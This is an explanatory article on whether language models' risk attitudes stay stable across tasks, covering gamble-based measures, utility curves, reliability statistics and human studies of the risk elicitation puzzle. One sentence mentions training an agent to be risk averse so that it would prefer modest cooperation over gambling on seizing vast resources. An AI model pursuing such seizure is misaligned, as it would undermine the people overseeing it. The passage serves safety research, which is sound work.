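# How stable are language models' risk attitudes across tasks and domains?

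## How risk attitudes are measured in people and in language models

A risk attitude is the degree to which someone's choices under uncertainty depart from choosing whatever pays best on average. Economists and psychologists have measured it in people for decades, mostly with small gambles, computer games and questionnaires. They expect risk attitudes to affect larger decisions, such as how much insurance a household buys or whether a patient accepts an operation that may cure or kill them. More recently, researchers have used the same methods on large language models, which now advise people on such decisions and sometimes act on their behalf.

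A model that turns down a coin flip for money and takes a smaller sure sum might also steer a user towards more insurance, a lower-risk pension fund, or the treatment with the narrower range of outcomes. Whether it does depends partly on what the coin flip measured.

### Scoring a single gamble

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A gamble that pays 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, which is how much the chooser gives up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. Someone who is indifferent between this gamble and a sure 7 tokens has a risk premium of 3 tokens, or 30% of the expected value. A positive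 risk premium means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality, and a negative one means risk seeking. Insurance depends on buyers having positive risk premiums, since a policy normally costs more than the average loss it covers.

Experimenters can't observe a certainty equivalent directly, so they estimate it from a series of choices. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models this gamble against each whole-token sure amount from 5 to 15, repeating each comparison 50 times. A model that maximises expected value chooses the gamble over sure amounts up to 9 and chooses the sure amount from 11 upwards. At 10, the options have equal expected value. If the model takes the sure amount at 10, it switches somewhere between 9 and 10, but we can't tell exactly where because the experiment didn't test any amounts in between.

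Mikaelson and colleagues settle the matter with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the probability of taking the sure amount x:

Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x)))

They define the certainty equivalent as the point where the curve crosses one half, x = −b₀/b₁. With a clean switch, the crossing falls in the middle of the gap, at about 9.5, with a 95% interval of 9.02 to 9.98. So a score of 9.5 counts as risk neutral, and the apparent premium of half a token comes from the spacing of the sure amounts. A model that broke the tie the other way would score 10.5. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed a real departure from risk neutrality when it chose on behalf of a human, scoring 7.76.

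Comparisons of premiums have to account for the sign convention and the spread of the gamble. In their experiments with dollar gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent, so a cautious model gets a negative percentage. The spread matters because it limits how large a premium can be. In one of their scenarios, a school superintendent must choose between a curriculum with a known average test score and one that yields either 82 or 58 at even odds, for an expected value of 70. No sensible chooser would value the gamble below its worst outcome, so even the most cautious superintendent would show a premium of 12 points, or 17%. In the token gamble, the same degree of caution would show up as 100%. For comparisons across scenarios, they therefore rescale the certainty equivalent to run from 0 at the worst payoff to 1 at the best, with 0.5 as neutral.

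### Two utility curves

A certainty equivalent describes a chooser's attitude to only one gamble. To draw conclusions about other gambles, economists usually assume that the chooser assigns a utility u(x) to each payoff x and picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the curve of u(x) flattens as x grows, the chooser is risk averse, because the first 10 tokens add more utility than the next 10. Most studies use one of two forms of this curve.

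The first has constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −exp(−ax), with a > 0

Adding the same sum to every payoff leaves this chooser's decisions unchanged, and a larger a means more caution. The second has constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−g) / (1−g), with log x in its place when g = 1

Here, multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which option is preferred. A g of zero means risk neutrality, a positive g means risk aversion, and a negative g means risk seeking.

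Under either curve, the certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. For the token gamble, the second curve gives 20 × (1/2)^(1/(1−g)), which is about 7.4 tokens when g = 0.3 and 5 when g = 0.5. The first curve gives about 7.6 tokens when a = 0.05. A model that switches between 7 and 8 tokens therefore fits both curves, though their predictions differ once the stakes change. When g is 1 or higher, the second curve assigns a payoff of zero a utility of negative infinity, so any positive sure amount beats the gamble.

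A flattening utility curve also mixes two reasons a person might refuse a gamble. She may dislike uncertainty, or she may have little use for the larger prize. Mikaelson and colleagues make this point about their own tasks. They fit no utility curve to their models because, they say, earlier work does not support a single stable one.

### Price lists, games and a questionnaire

The best-known gambling measure, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), is a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row, so the tenth row is a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. The safe lottery has the higher expected value in the first four rows and the risky lottery in the other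 six, so a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices and then switches to the risky lottery. After all ten choices, the experimenters draw one row at random and play the chosen lottery for money.

The count of safe choices is the score, and it maps onto a range for the parameter g above.

| Safe choices | Range of g | Holt and Laury's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving |
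| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed |

About two thirds of the subjects made more than four safe choices. The list also provides a crude check on comprehension, because anyone who switches to the risky lottery and then back to the safe one has contradicted themselves, as 28 of 212 people did in the first round.

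The token task described earlier is a certainty-equivalent ladder, a method similar to Holt and Laury's. It keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount, whereas Holt and Laury keep the prizes fixed and vary the odds. The token task requires simpler arithmetic and gives a result directly in tokens or dollars, without assuming a shape for the utility curve.

Psychologists have tended to prefer games such as the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which a player presses a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds a little money to a temporary bank, 5 cents in the version that UBC Sauder's *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)* describes. The player can cash in at any time and move to the next balloon, but loses the money in the temporary bank if the balloon bursts first. In the original 2002 design, the chance of bursting starts at 1 in 128 and rises with every pump.

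If each pump earns 5 cents and the balloon is equally likely to burst on any of 128 pumps, the chance of surviving k pumps is (128 − k)/128, and the expected winnings are 5k(128 − k)/128 cents. Expected winnings peak at $1.60 with 64 pumps. People in the original experiment averaged about 28 pumps, worth roughly $1.09. But players don't know the odds and have to learn them from burst balloons, so this gap isn't clear evidence of risk aversion. The usual score is even harder to interpret because it averages pumps only on balloons that did not burst, which excludes the trials on which a bold player was going furthest.

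In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are losing cards, how many points each good card earns and how many a losing card costs. Turning over a losing card ends the round. For example, a round might have one losing card that costs 250 points, with each good card earning 10. With n cards left, turning over another gains points on average as long as 10(n − 1) exceeds 250, which is true until 26 cards remain. A risk-neutral player therefore turns over six cards (a seventh makes no difference on average). In one version, the player turns over cards one at a time and sees each result; in another, the player decides beforehand how many to turn over. Researchers designed the first version to provoke emotion and the second to allow calculation.

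Questionnaires skip the gamble entirely. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, exists in a 30-item version by Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*. It asks how likely the respondent would be to do various risky things, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The items fall into five domains:

- ethical, such as having an affair with a married person
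- financial, such as putting 10% of a year's income into a new business
- health and safety, such as unprotected sex
- social, such as disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue
- recreational, such as a weekend sky-diving class

Each domain has six items and its own total, from 6 to 42. On a companion form, people rate how risky each activity seems. These ratings matter because a person who takes up sky-diving may like danger or may believe that sky-diving is quite safe. Even five domains may be too few to cover questions about medical treatments. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of medical risk attitudes in the United States, found signs that these attitudes form a separate domain.

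### Putting the tasks to a model

Language models receive these tasks as text. Mikaelson and colleagues' token prompt describes a choice game with two options and requires an answer of A or B in a fixed format. They present the options in both orders to cancel any tendency to pick the first, and they don't indicate that the choice belongs to a series with different amounts. Small decisions about wording can matter a good deal. Their prompt for dollar gambles includes the gamble's expected value alongside the payoffs, so a model can give the risk-neutral answer by comparing two numbers. The token prompt omits the expected value, so the model would have to calculate it.

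In a game with several steps, a language model needs a record of what it has already done. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the balloon task to 35 models by adding each past move to the prompt before asking for the next one. The models read a history of their own pumps instead of watching a balloon swell, as a person would.

A model's score can also depend on temperature, which controls how the program picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the model assigns. At 1.0 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Mikaelson and colleagues sampled at 1.0 with 50 repeats, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a true fifty-fifty split. Coda-Forno and colleagues used zero, which makes the result repeatable but hides the difference between a model that gives "pump"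 a 51% probability and one that gives it 99%. Their models, which date from 2023 or earlier, mostly either never took a risk in the balloon task or always risked everything. They interpreted this as a failure to understand the risks, but the temperature setting may have made the models' behavior look more extreme.

Researchers can also read the probabilities a model assigns to each answer instead of sampling answers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this for the card task, the balloon task and DOSPERT with four small open models. For a questionnaire item, the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 give an average rating with no sampling noise, and this average reveals shifts in attitude too small to change the most probable answer. The method requires access to those probabilities, which the companies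 behind the strongest closed models often restrict. It is also harder to apply to models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of each answer then depends on the reasoning that preceded it.

### What goes missing on the way

Holt and Laury paid their subjects, who were more cautious with real money when the stakes were high. With the prizes multiplied by 90, the 18 people who faced these choices made 5.3 safe choices on average when the money was imaginary and 7.2 when it was real, so they had underestimated their own caution when imagining the stakes. Six of the 18 refused any chance of the worst prize.

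Every payoff offered to a language model is hypothetical, and researchers have no paid condition for comparison. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine an allocation of processors or money for a user, but did not try to convince them that anyone would deliver it. It is hard to know what 20 tokens are worth to a model when it is asked "which option is better for YOU". Models' training text also includes a great deal about how people behave in experiments with money gambles, so a cautious answer may reproduce the behavior of human subjects.

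The balloon task and the one-at-a-time card task work on people partly through suspense, and there is little reason to think that a line of text reporting another successful pump has the same effect on a model. The human evidence for the balloon task does not carry over to models either. Lejuez, Read and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*, found that people who pumped more also scored higher on impulsivity and sensation seeking, and reported more addictive and unsafe behaviour. Whether a model's pumps correlate with anything else it does has to be tested separately.

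### Stability and consistency

A dependable score must be both stable and consistent. It is stable if the answers stay the same when the question is repeated or changed trivially, such as by swapping the order of the options, writing "5 in 10 times" for "50%", or, as Mikaelson and colleagues did, mentioning that it is a Tuesday. It is consistent if the same attitude appears when the task itself changes, as when the payoffs grow from ten dollars to ten million, the winnings go to a user, or the gamble becomes a decision about a pension fund or a disease.

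A model's risk attitude can be stable under rewording but inconsistent across tasks. The model might value the token gamble at 9.5 however the question is worded, yet avoid risk when the money belongs to retired teachers. An unstable score is plainly a defect, because nothing relevant has changed between askings. Inconsistency across tasks is harder to fault, because different measures agree only weakly in people too, and sometimes for good reason. A fund manager who gambles with her own bonus but plays safe with other people's pensions may be behaving properly, though her choices with the bonus would be a poor guide to her choices with the pensions.

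## What a stable risk attitude would require

People who say that a language model has a stable risk attitude can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. In rising order of difficulty:

1. The model's answers are stable when someone repeats the question. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability.
2. They are also stable under rewording. This is parallel-forms reliability.
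3. Its caution is consistent between tasks, such as a price list and a card game. This is convergent validity.
4. Its score predicts its choices in a domain that the tests did not cover. This is predictive validity.
5. A common cause inside the model produces its caution in all these tasks, so that changing its attitude in one task changes it in the others.

A model that passes the easier tests may still fail the harder ones. For example, a program that always answered "A" would be perfectly repeatable, but it would fail a test that swapped the options because its choice would change.

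A language model's answers can also be repeatable within each kind of question but inconsistent between kinds. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and had them judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms on that person's behalf. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others presented two offers with prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent. For example, if the person would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $250 and up to $350 for one listed at $320, the second flight is the worse deal by $20, so its price should have to fall by that amount. The models' answers to the two kinds of question differed greatly, in a way that averaging over repeats does not remove. The questions did not involve risk, but risk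 tasks such as price lists and card games differ from each other at least as much as these questions do.

If a model's risk attitude is stable, its risk score has to predict its choices in a new domain better than a forecast that ignores the score. For example, if most models usually pick the option with the higher expected value, guessing that option for every model will usually be right without using any scores.

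A model's choices in one task can predict its choices in another even if no risk attitude causes either. For example, a model that calculates expected value whenever a prompt contains numbers will choose consistently across many numerical tasks. To look for a common cause, experimenters have to train or steer a model towards caution in one task, then measure its choices in tasks left out of the training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be cautious with their own resources. In two of Google's Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to gambles over GPU hours and more weakly to gambles over lives saved. Such experiments also need control tasks where choices should not change, because training that makes a model refuse more often or calculate less well could shift many choices at once.

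### Level and ranking

Researchers who report that risk attitudes carry over between two tasks may mean that each model is equally cautious in both, or only that the models that are more cautious in one task are also more cautious in the other.

Suppose three models have certainty equivalents of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 in a money gamble, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 in a medical decision. Their ranking is the same in both tasks, and the correlation is 1. But all three models are far more cautious about medicine, so using the money scores to predict the medical scores would give a prediction 0.20 too high for every model. Now suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 for money and 0.49, 0.48 and 0.50 for medicine. The correlation is −0.5, but each model's money score is within 0.02 of its medical score.

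A hospital that wants the most cautious of several models needs their ranking by caution to hold across tasks. A bank that has already installed one model needs to know how cautious that model is, and a correlation across several models doesn't provide that.

### How noise hides agreement

Correlations between tasks also depend on how well each task measures anything. A task's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between the models, with the rest being noise. Noise pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

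observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of uncertainty preferences, gives 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between measures of the same thing. The two tasks would fall below that threshold even though they measure closely related things.

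Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* does this for two standard attention tasks. With reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.66, an observed correlation of about 0.3 becomes an estimated true correlation of about 0.5. The estimate is only as accurate as the reliabilities used to calculate it. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would give an estimate of 1.1, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

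An experimenter can ask a language model the same question fifty times and average away most of the sampling noise, which is harder to do with people. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording. If that effect doesn't carry over to the second task, it lowers the correlation between the tasks just as noise does. A reliability estimate based only on repeats of one wording will therefore be too high, so researchers need to vary the wording as well.

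### Too little variation, too few models

Reliability depends on how much the tested models differ from one another, as well as on the task. Suppose the noise in a measured certainty equivalent in the token gamble has a standard deviation of 0.3 tokens. If the models' true values have a standard deviation of 1 token, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.09), or 0.92. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.2 tokens, the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or 0.31. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8 and both tasks are equally reliable, this drop in reliability lowers the observed correlation from 0.73 to 0.25, even though the measurement noise is the same.

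Statisticians call this restriction of range. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, described a version of it in psychology, where some of the most dependable experiments are poor at telling people apart. An effect replicates easily when nearly everyone shows it to the same degree, but people then differ too little for the experiment to distinguish them well.

Recent language models may have the same problem. When nine models chose tokens for themselves, Mikaelson and colleagues got a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50, the neutral score, for five of them, and 9.60 and 9.64 for two more. Only Claude Opus 5, at 9.10, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 10.44, were further from neutral, so any correlation with another task would depend mostly on those two. A low correlation in such a panel would not show that the models were inconsistent, because models that are risk neutral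 in every task keep the same level of caution throughout, and only noise would determine how they rank.

Nine models is also a very small sample. An observed correlation of 0.5 across nine independent cases has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.87. Rankings are just as fragile. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on a drone task, a medical task and an investment task. Five of them kept the same order relative to each other in all three, but the sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Six models form 15 pairs, and moving one model from one end of the ranking to the other reverses five of them. This change alone lowers the rank correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) from 1 to 0.33.

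The cases are also not independent. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of language models from their behavior alone, and models from the same series ended up next to each other. If a study tests two models from each of three companies, and caution depends mostly on the company's training methods, the study has closer to three independent observations than six. Models from different companies also share a good deal of training text. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds no clear principles for deciding what would make a sample of language models representative.

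### What should stay constant as the stakes grow

We need to know how a consistent chooser would behave before we can call a model inconsistent across stakes, and the two utility curves introduced earlier imply very different behavior. The table shows what a coin flip between a prize and nothing is worth to a chooser with constant absolute risk aversion (a = 0.01 per dollar) and to one with constant relative risk aversion (g = 0.5). Both start with no wealth.

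| Prize | Expected value | Value with a = 0.01 | Value with g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 | $2.50 |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | $25 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 | $250 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $69 | $2,500 |

Each chooser's parameter is constant from top to bottom, but the risk premium rises from 2.5% of the expected value to almost 99% for the chooser with constant a and stays at 50% for the chooser with constant g. A model whose percentage premium rises with the stakes could therefore be consistent by the constant-a standard and inconsistent by the constant-g standard. An experimenter has to test several stakes to find out which curve, if either, the model follows.

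With a = 0.01, no coin flip of this kind is worth more than $69.31, however large the prize. Dhoot and colleagues chose this curve as their training target partly because of that ceiling. An AI agent with this curve would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating with people than gamble on seizing vast resources. Its choices also don't depend on what it already owns, so they are easy to grade.

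Under constant relative risk aversion, by contrast, the value of a gamble depends heavily on the chooser's wealth. If the chooser with g = 0.5 has $10,000 in the bank, the coin flip for $100 is worth $49.94 to it, so it is almost risk neutral. A language model has no bank balance unless the prompt supplies one, so a researcher who estimates g has to assume a figure, and the estimate will depend on that assumption.

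Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that the problem with extrapolating from small stakes applies to far more than one choice of curve. Suppose a woman would refuse a coin flip between losing $10 and gaining $11 however rich she was, and only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. If the last $10 she owns are worth an average of 1 unit per dollar, her refusal means that the next $11 are worth at most 10 units in total, or 10/11 of a unit per dollar. She would refuse again if she were $11 richer, so the $11 after that are worth at most (10/11)² of a unit per dollar, and so on. By the time she is $880 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1/2,000 of a unit.

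Any gain, however large, adds at most 110 units to her utility. The same reasoning applied to losses shows that losing $100 subtracts at least 149 units. She must therefore refuse a coin flip that could lose her $100, no matter how much she could win. For example, the chooser with a = 0.01 narrowly refuses the $10 and $11 bet, and it refuses every coin flip that puts more than $69.31 at risk.

Rabin gets similar results without assuming that a person refuses the bet at every level of wealth. Someone who refuses to risk $100 to win $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse to risk $4,000 to win $635,670.

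Many people turn down small bets like these, but almost no one would turn down the large ones. Rabin concludes that their caution over small sums has little to do with the declining value of extra wealth. He suggests that it comes from loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain) and a habit of judging each gamble in isolation. The token gamble contains no losses, so it is a poor test for loss aversion. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that extrapolating from small-stakes data gives counterintuitive predictions even when choices are partly random.

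I expect extrapolating from a single small gamble to large decisions to produce errors in both directions. Caution over $10 can imply absurd caution over $10,000 if we fit the wrong curve. A chooser with a sensible attitude to wealth should also be neutral over $10, even if they would pay well above the expected loss to insure a house.

### Why two choices might differ

Suppose that a model gambles with tokens but plays safe with a patient. A different attitude to risk is one explanation among several.

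The model may think the medical option is riskier than the prompt states. It might doubt the 50% figure or imagine complications the prompt doesn't mention. A risk attitude is how a chooser responds to a given amount of perceived risk, so two choosers with the same attitude will act differently if they perceive different risks. Sun and colleagues address this by having models rate the risk before deciding.

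The goods may also differ in how useful an extra unit is. Mikaelson and colleagues compare a sure 4 with an even chance of 0 or 10, in units that could be dollars or doses of a life-saving medicine. If only four patients need a dose, the sure option saves four lives and the gamble saves two on average. A doctor who maximises expected lives saved will take the four doses, but she would look risk averse if her choice were scored in doses.

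The model may instead apply a different rule. For example, if a fund must stay above a legal minimum, an adviser who treats that minimum as inviolable will look extremely cautious near it and perhaps risk-neutral well above it. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model's answers hold steady under rewording when only one rule plausibly applies to the scenario, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

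Finally, the difference may be noise. Experimenters can check for each of these explanations by asking for a risk rating, stating the outcomes in lives instead of doses, moving the legal minimum, or repeating the question.

In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) describe a deeper difficulty in studies of human subjects. Researchers can test whether preferences are stable across tasks only by assuming that the tasks measure the same preference, and they can test that assumption only by assuming that preferences are stable. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four paid tasks and had them rate how risky each of their own choices was. The students' risk-taking varied a great deal between tasks, but their ratings varied with it, so they seem to have known when they were taking more risk. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that we can't simply call such behavior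 inconsistent. This is a fair defense of the students' rationality, but it doesn't help predict their choices in one task from their choices in another.

### One set of preferences or several

All of this assumes that a model has one set of preferences for the tasks to measure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open models, but they didn't use gambles. The models compared pairs of jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

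If a model ranks the items in a single order and adds random noise to each comparison, its choices must satisfy a condition. When it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this condition more often than noise could explain, and they still did so when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

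Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each comparison, it draws one ordering at random, with some more likely than others, and chooses by it. The model predicted comparisons left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did in most cases. The effective number of orderings in the car dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

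The evidence against a single ordering with independent noise is stronger than the evidence for several coherent orderings. Gemma 4 31B also broke the condition in the car dilemmas, yet the fit found only one ordering for it, so something other than multiple orderings must explain its contradictions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings. Some orderings clearly reflect confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in another.

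Still, a mixture of this kind would matter for risk scores. A model might answer the token question in one of two ways, at random. Half the time it is neutral and takes the sure amount only from 10 tokens upwards, and half the time it is cautious and takes anything from 7. Over many repeats it will take 7, 8 or 9 tokens half the time, and the fitted certainty equivalent will be about 8. Repeating the whole study could give 8 again, though the model never answers like a chooser who values the gamble at 8. A user who asks only once gets an answer based on either the neutral rule or the cautious one. Plotting the choices would show the mixture as a flat stretch at 50%, which the single score hides.

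### Caution that varies with the situation

A good adviser should recommend different amounts of risk to different clients. A young worker with decades to recover from a loss can reasonably hold more shares than a retiree who needs the money next year. The adviser's own attitude to risk may be the same in both cases, because the clients' circumstances account for the difference. But she should get from a client's circumstances and wishes to a recommendation in the same way each time.

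Mikaelson and colleagues point out that caution is harder to predict from a test when it depends on context. A model that applies the same rule everywhere is easy to predict, even where the rule leads to bad advice.

Personality psychologists have faced a similar problem. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed reconciling varying behavior with a stable character by looking for stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behavior". *Micro-Discipline* gives the example of someone who stays composed under routine pressure but reacts strongly to perceived social rejection. An average of the two reactions would describe neither, but the pattern may recur for years. According to *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves*, psychologists now widely accept that people vary across situations in ways that are stable over time.

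A language model could have a risk attitude in this sense without having one general level of caution. Kimi K3 scored 7.76 in the token gamble when choosing for a human and 9.60 when choosing for itself. If that difference is part of a stable profile, it should reappear under new wordings and when dollars replace tokens. Researchers would have to write down the rule they expect to hold before collecting the new data, because some list of if-then rules will fit any set of choices after the fact. They would also need many more measurements than for a single score. Five domains, three kinds of beneficiary and four sizes of stake make 60 combinations, and researchers would have to test each one with its own series of sure amounts, wordings and repeats.

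## Why different measures of risk preference disagree in people

Researchers have compared measures of risk-taking far more thoroughly in people than in language models, and in people the measures agree only weakly. In the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Slovic already doubted that risk-taking was a single attribute. Holzmeister and Stefan reviewed the studies that followed and counted about 90 correlations between pairs of tasks, ranging from −0.33 to 0.86. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its current name. "Elicitation" here means measuring an attitude by having people make choices, and "risk preference" is the usual term in this literature for a risk attitude.

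### Six tasks and 1,507 people

Pedroni and colleagues recruited 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin and had them do six tasks for real money. Three were the balloon task, the Columbia Card Task and Holt and Laury's list. The fourth was a longer price list with 56 pairs of gambles, many with possible losses. In the fifth, a computer adjusted each pair of gambles based on earlier choices to approach the point where the person was indifferent between the two. In the sixth, people judged their odds of winning from a grid of black and white marbles.

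The researchers first compared each person's choices with those of someone who maximises expected value. By this standard, every participant was risk averse in the balloon task, but 79% were risk seeking in the card task. Only 13% of people kept the same label in all six tasks, and even that figure overstates how consistent people are. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each task, so that each "person" had scores from six different people, 9% still kept the same label because most people are risk averse in most tasks.

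Some of the gap between balloons and cards comes from how the tasks work. With balloons, most people stop well short of the 64 pumps that pay best on average. But Pedroni and colleagues added rounds to the card game with up to 28 losing cards out of 32, where turning over even one card is usually a bad bet. Someone who always stopped in the middle would therefore look timid with balloons and reckless with cards.

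Besides this difference in level, people's rankings also changed from task to task. Across the 15 pairs formed by the six tasks, rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and more than half were below 0.15. The highest was between the two price lists, which are nearly the same kind of task.

Pedroni and colleagues then tested whether the quantities behind a person's choices stay fixed across tasks even when the choices differ. They fitted cumulative prospect theory to three of the tasks. The theory uses three numbers to describe how strongly a person responds to larger payoffs, how much they distort probabilities, and how loss-averse they are. A loss-aversion value of 2 means that losing a dollar counts twice as much as winning one. The median loss-aversion values were 1.36 and 1.64 in the two lottery tasks and 0.43 in the card task, so the typical participant seemed to weigh losses more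 than gains in the lotteries and less than gains in the card task. People who ranked high on one of the three numbers in one task also did not reliably rank high on it in another, and no correlation between tasks was larger than 0.12.

### Questionnaires agree with each other

The same participants also filled in questionnaires, which gave different results. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) analysed 39 measures of three types. Propensity measures, such as DOSPERT, are based on people's reports of their tendencies. Frequency measures are based on how often people do things such as smoke, drink or gamble. Behavioral measures come from tasks such as lotteries and the balloon game. Six months later, 109 of the participants took the whole battery again.

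| Type of measure | Number | Average correlation within the type | Average retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 22 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Frequency | 8 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioral | 9 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The propensity and frequency measures correlated with each other at 0.13 on average. The behavioral tasks correlated at 0.06 with the propensity measures and 0.03 with the frequency measures. How someone plays a task like the balloon game is therefore a very poor predictor of how willing she says she is to take risks or how much she drinks.

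Frey and colleagues also asked whether one general factor lies behind all 39 measures, as researchers on intelligence have found for mental tests. They used a bifactor model, which splits each score into parts:

score = (a × general factor) + (b × specific factor) + remainder

The general factor, which the researchers called R, can contribute to every measure. Each specific factor covers a cluster of related measures, such as those about health or money, and is uncorrelated with R. The coefficients a and b, called loadings, are estimated from the correlations in the data.

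Many of the propensity and frequency measures loaded on the general factor, R, but the behavioral tasks hardly did. Several lottery tasks shared a specific factor, though it was not very stable over time. R was very stable, with a retest correlation of 0.85 over six months. The health items of DOSPERT alone correlated with R at 0.79, and a single question about general willingness to take risks correlated with it at 0.57.

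This is good evidence that people describe their own risk-taking in a stable way, and that these descriptions correlate with the risks they report having taken. It is weaker evidence that a single attitude underlies everything they do. The whole model explained 31% of the variation in the scores, and the general factor, R, accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models of intelligence explain about half. The frequency measures are also self-reports, so part of the agreement may come from people describing themselves the same way in both kinds of measure.

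A much larger body of data shows the same divide. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They estimated average reliabilities of 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. Propensity measures correlated with each other at 0.41 and behavioral tasks with each other at 0.20, while correlations between types were about 0.1 or lower. Nearly all the tasks concerned money, which should have raised their correlations with each other, whereas the propensity measures ranged over health, driving, work and sport.

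### Noise in the scores

The simplest explanation is that people have one risk attitude and the tasks measure it badly. Noise lowers the correlations between measures, and most of the variation in scores on a task with a reliability of 0.25 is noise.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, worked out corrections for experiments in which people do each task twice. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ are a person's scores on two rounds of task A, and B₁ and B₂ are her scores on task B. Each score is her true value plus noise. If the noise is independent from one round to the next, then A₁ and A₂ vary together only because of the true values, and their covariance equals the variance of those true values. The corrected correlation is therefore

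cov(A₁, B₁) / √(cov(A₁, A₂) × cov(B₁, B₂))

The same method works in a regression, where researchers keep only the part of one score that the duplicate also predicts. Gillen and colleagues applied their methods to repeated paid surveys of students at Caltech, and the results of three classic experiments changed substantially. They warn that scholars who ignore measurement error may mistake a badly measured old phenomenon for a new one. On this view, what look like separate attitudes to balloons and to lotteries might be two noisy measures of the same attitude to risk.

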